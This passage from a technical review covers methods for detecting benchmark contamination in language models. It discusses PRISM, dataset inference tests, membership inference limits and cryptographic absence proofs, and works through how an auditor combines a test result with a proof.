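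Shetty and colleagues tested PRISM on four clean models from the Pythia family with eight datasets, and it correctly reported absence in all 32 cases. For a contaminated model with 410 million parameters, it never reported absence when the reference model had about a billion parameters. With smaller reference models, of 70 and 160 million parameters, it wrongly reported absence in six of eight cases.

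This is a serious problem for audits of leading models, because the reference model has to be older than the benchmark and so will often be weaker than the model under test. Shetty and colleagues used a smaller reference for larger models, but all of those models were clean. In the only experiments with a contaminated model larger than its reference, PRISM usually failed. PRISM also assumes that the developer used all of a dataset or none of it, so it cannot rule out a partial leak of the questions.

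### How reliable the tests are in practice

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) evaluated three other tests on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Of the 335 results, 201 (60%) were correct. Always answering "not trained on this" would have been correct at least 214 times, because most cases involved data the model had not seen.

They name two causes of failure:

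- **Distribution shift.** LLM Dataset Inference compares a model's scores on the suspect data with its scores on unseen data of the same kind. Zarzecki and colleagues used benchmarks' test questions as the unseen data and their training questions as the suspect data. The test wrongly flagged all three sizes of OLMo 2 on both MMLU and DROP, perhaps because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty or style.
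- **Scale.** Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a generator to write the comparison data. With only 2,000 documents to learn from, the generator wrote text that a classifier could easily tell from the real thing. Given much more data, the method's score rose from 12 to 23 correct results out of 32.

The third test, CoDeC, checks whether a model's predictions get worse when it is given another example from the same dataset, which would suggest memorisation. It could separate broad types of data, but within a single benchmark it gave similar scores to the parts the model had been trained on and the parts it hadn't.

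An evaluator can prevent distribution shift by choosing a random part of a new benchmark and never publishing it. The unpublished questions are then a fair comparison for the published ones.

The number of questions also limits how small a leak the auditor can detect. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for a test that flags 5% of clean models and should catch 80% of contaminated ones. The number of questions it needs is roughly

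$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.49}{\alpha e}\right)^2.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of questions that leaked, and $e$ is how far a leak shifts a question's average score, in standard deviations. If $e = 1$, the auditor needs about 620 questions to detect a 10% leak and about 62,000 to detect a 1% leak. These estimates are optimistic, since in nine experiments that met the researchers' validity checks, tests of the recommended size caught contamination only 1% to 74% of the time. By contrast, an absence proof fails if the committed corpus contains even one leaked question.

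Shihab and colleagues also measured the effect of training on near-copies. They trained a small model on four copies of each leaked question and compared its prediction error on those questions with its error on similar unseen ones. Paraphrases produced about 70% of the effect of exact copies, and questions with shuffled words about 44%. Training on the answers alone had no detectable effect. The comparison is rough because the versions did not contain equal amounts of text, but it suggests that a test can find both paraphrases and exact copies.

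### Can membership inference prove presence or absence?

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang et al., 2024) argues that most membership inference tests cannot support an accusation that a model was trained on a particular text. If a model predicts a text unusually well, this is evidence of training on it only if the same model, trained without the text, would rarely predict it so well. To measure how rarely, the accuser would have to retrain the model many times without the text, which is far too expensive and requires knowing the rest of the training data.

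Researchers therefore use substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find fault with each. Texts written after the model's training differ from earlier texts in topic and style. Unpublished drafts of the text being tested are closer, but publishing the final version changes what other people write. A model that never saw the *Harry Potter* books would still predict the name "Harry Potter" better than a name the author had rejected, because many web pages discuss the books. This objection is weaker for benchmarks, since a discussion that gives away a question is contamination the auditor wants to find.

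*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* presents a method that selects a set of likely training examples and limits the expected share of mistakes among them. The method still needs data that the model has not seen, and its guarantee depends on that data resembling the examples under test.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence:

1. **Random strings.** The owner picks one string at random from a large set and publishes it with the data. If the set has a million strings, a clean model ranks the chosen one among its ten most likely with a probability of at most 10 in a million.
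2. **Watermarks.** The owner uses a secret key to bias the choice of words in the text, then looks for the same bias in the model's output.
3. **Verbatim extraction.** The model reproduces a long passage that it would be very unlikely to produce by chance, as ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did with benchmark questions. Even this does not show that an exact copy was in the corpus, since models can complete texts that they saw only as near-copies.

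The argument applies at least as strongly to tests for absence. To trust a clean result, the auditor has to know how often the same model would pass if it *had* trained on the benchmark. That again requires retraining, this time with the benchmark added, and PRISM's trained copy is only a substitute for that retrained model.

Random marks limit false accusations because the evaluator's random choices cannot affect a model that never trained on them. They do not guarantee that a test will detect contamination, because a contaminated model's behaviour depends on how many copies it trained on, what it trained on afterwards and whether the developer tried to hide the traces. If training on a question leaves no visible trace, no test of the model can do better than guessing.

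With a cryptographic absence proof, the auditor does not have to estimate how a hypothetical model would behave, because the proof concerns a committed set of texts.

### Combining a test result with a proof

Suppose that 10% of models like the one under audit are contaminated, and that a test catches 60% of contaminated models and flags 10% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are contaminated, and the test misses 40 of them. It also clears 810 of the 900 clean ones. The chance that a cleared model is contaminated is therefore

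$$\frac{40}{40 + 810} \approx 4.7\%.$$

A valid absence proof rules out some of these cases. Suppose that in 40 of the 100 contaminated models, exact copies were in the committed corpus, so the developer could not have produced the proof. The other 60 saw undeclared data or near-copies. If the test works equally well on both groups, the results are:

| Evidence | Contaminated models | Clean models | Chance of contamination |
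|---|---|---|---|
| Test clears the model, no proof | 40 | 810 | 4.7% |
| Test clears the model, valid proof | 24 | 810 | 2.9% |
| Test flags the model, no proof | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Test flags the model, valid proof | 36 | 90 | 29% |

The calculation is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. If the test caught 10% of contaminated models, a clean result would leave the original 10% chance unchanged. An auditor with access to the weights could estimate the catch rate by training copies of the model on similar new questions and testing those copies, although this would not show how well traces from early in training survive.

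Several of these tests together also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Many rely on the model's prediction error, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

### When the proof passes but the test flags the model

A flag does not invalidate the proof, because both results can be correct. In the example above, the model is still more likely to be clean than contaminated. The auditor should look for the cause, starting with the simplest checks:

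1. Run the same test on models that are older than the benchmark. If it flags them too, the test is probably at fault.
2. Confirm that the model under test is the one in the proof.
3. Search the committed corpus for paraphrases, translations and discussions of the questions.
4. Ask for commitments to any data that the proof left out, such as fine-tuning data, and for the history of the starting weights and any teacher models.
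5. Replay training steps, especially late ones, or look for sudden changes between saved checkpoints.

If DyePack gives a stronger flag, with seven active marks out of eight, and the other assumptions stay the same, the chance that the model is clean falls to about one in 55,000. If the developer has also proved that the marked questions are absent from the committed corpus, the auditor should suspect undeclared data or altered copies that kept the marks.

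If the cause remains unclear, the auditor should publish both results and ask the evaluator to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. A much lower score on the new questions would suggest that contamination raised the original score. If the two scores are close, the original score is probably a fair measure of the model's ability, whatever caused the flag.
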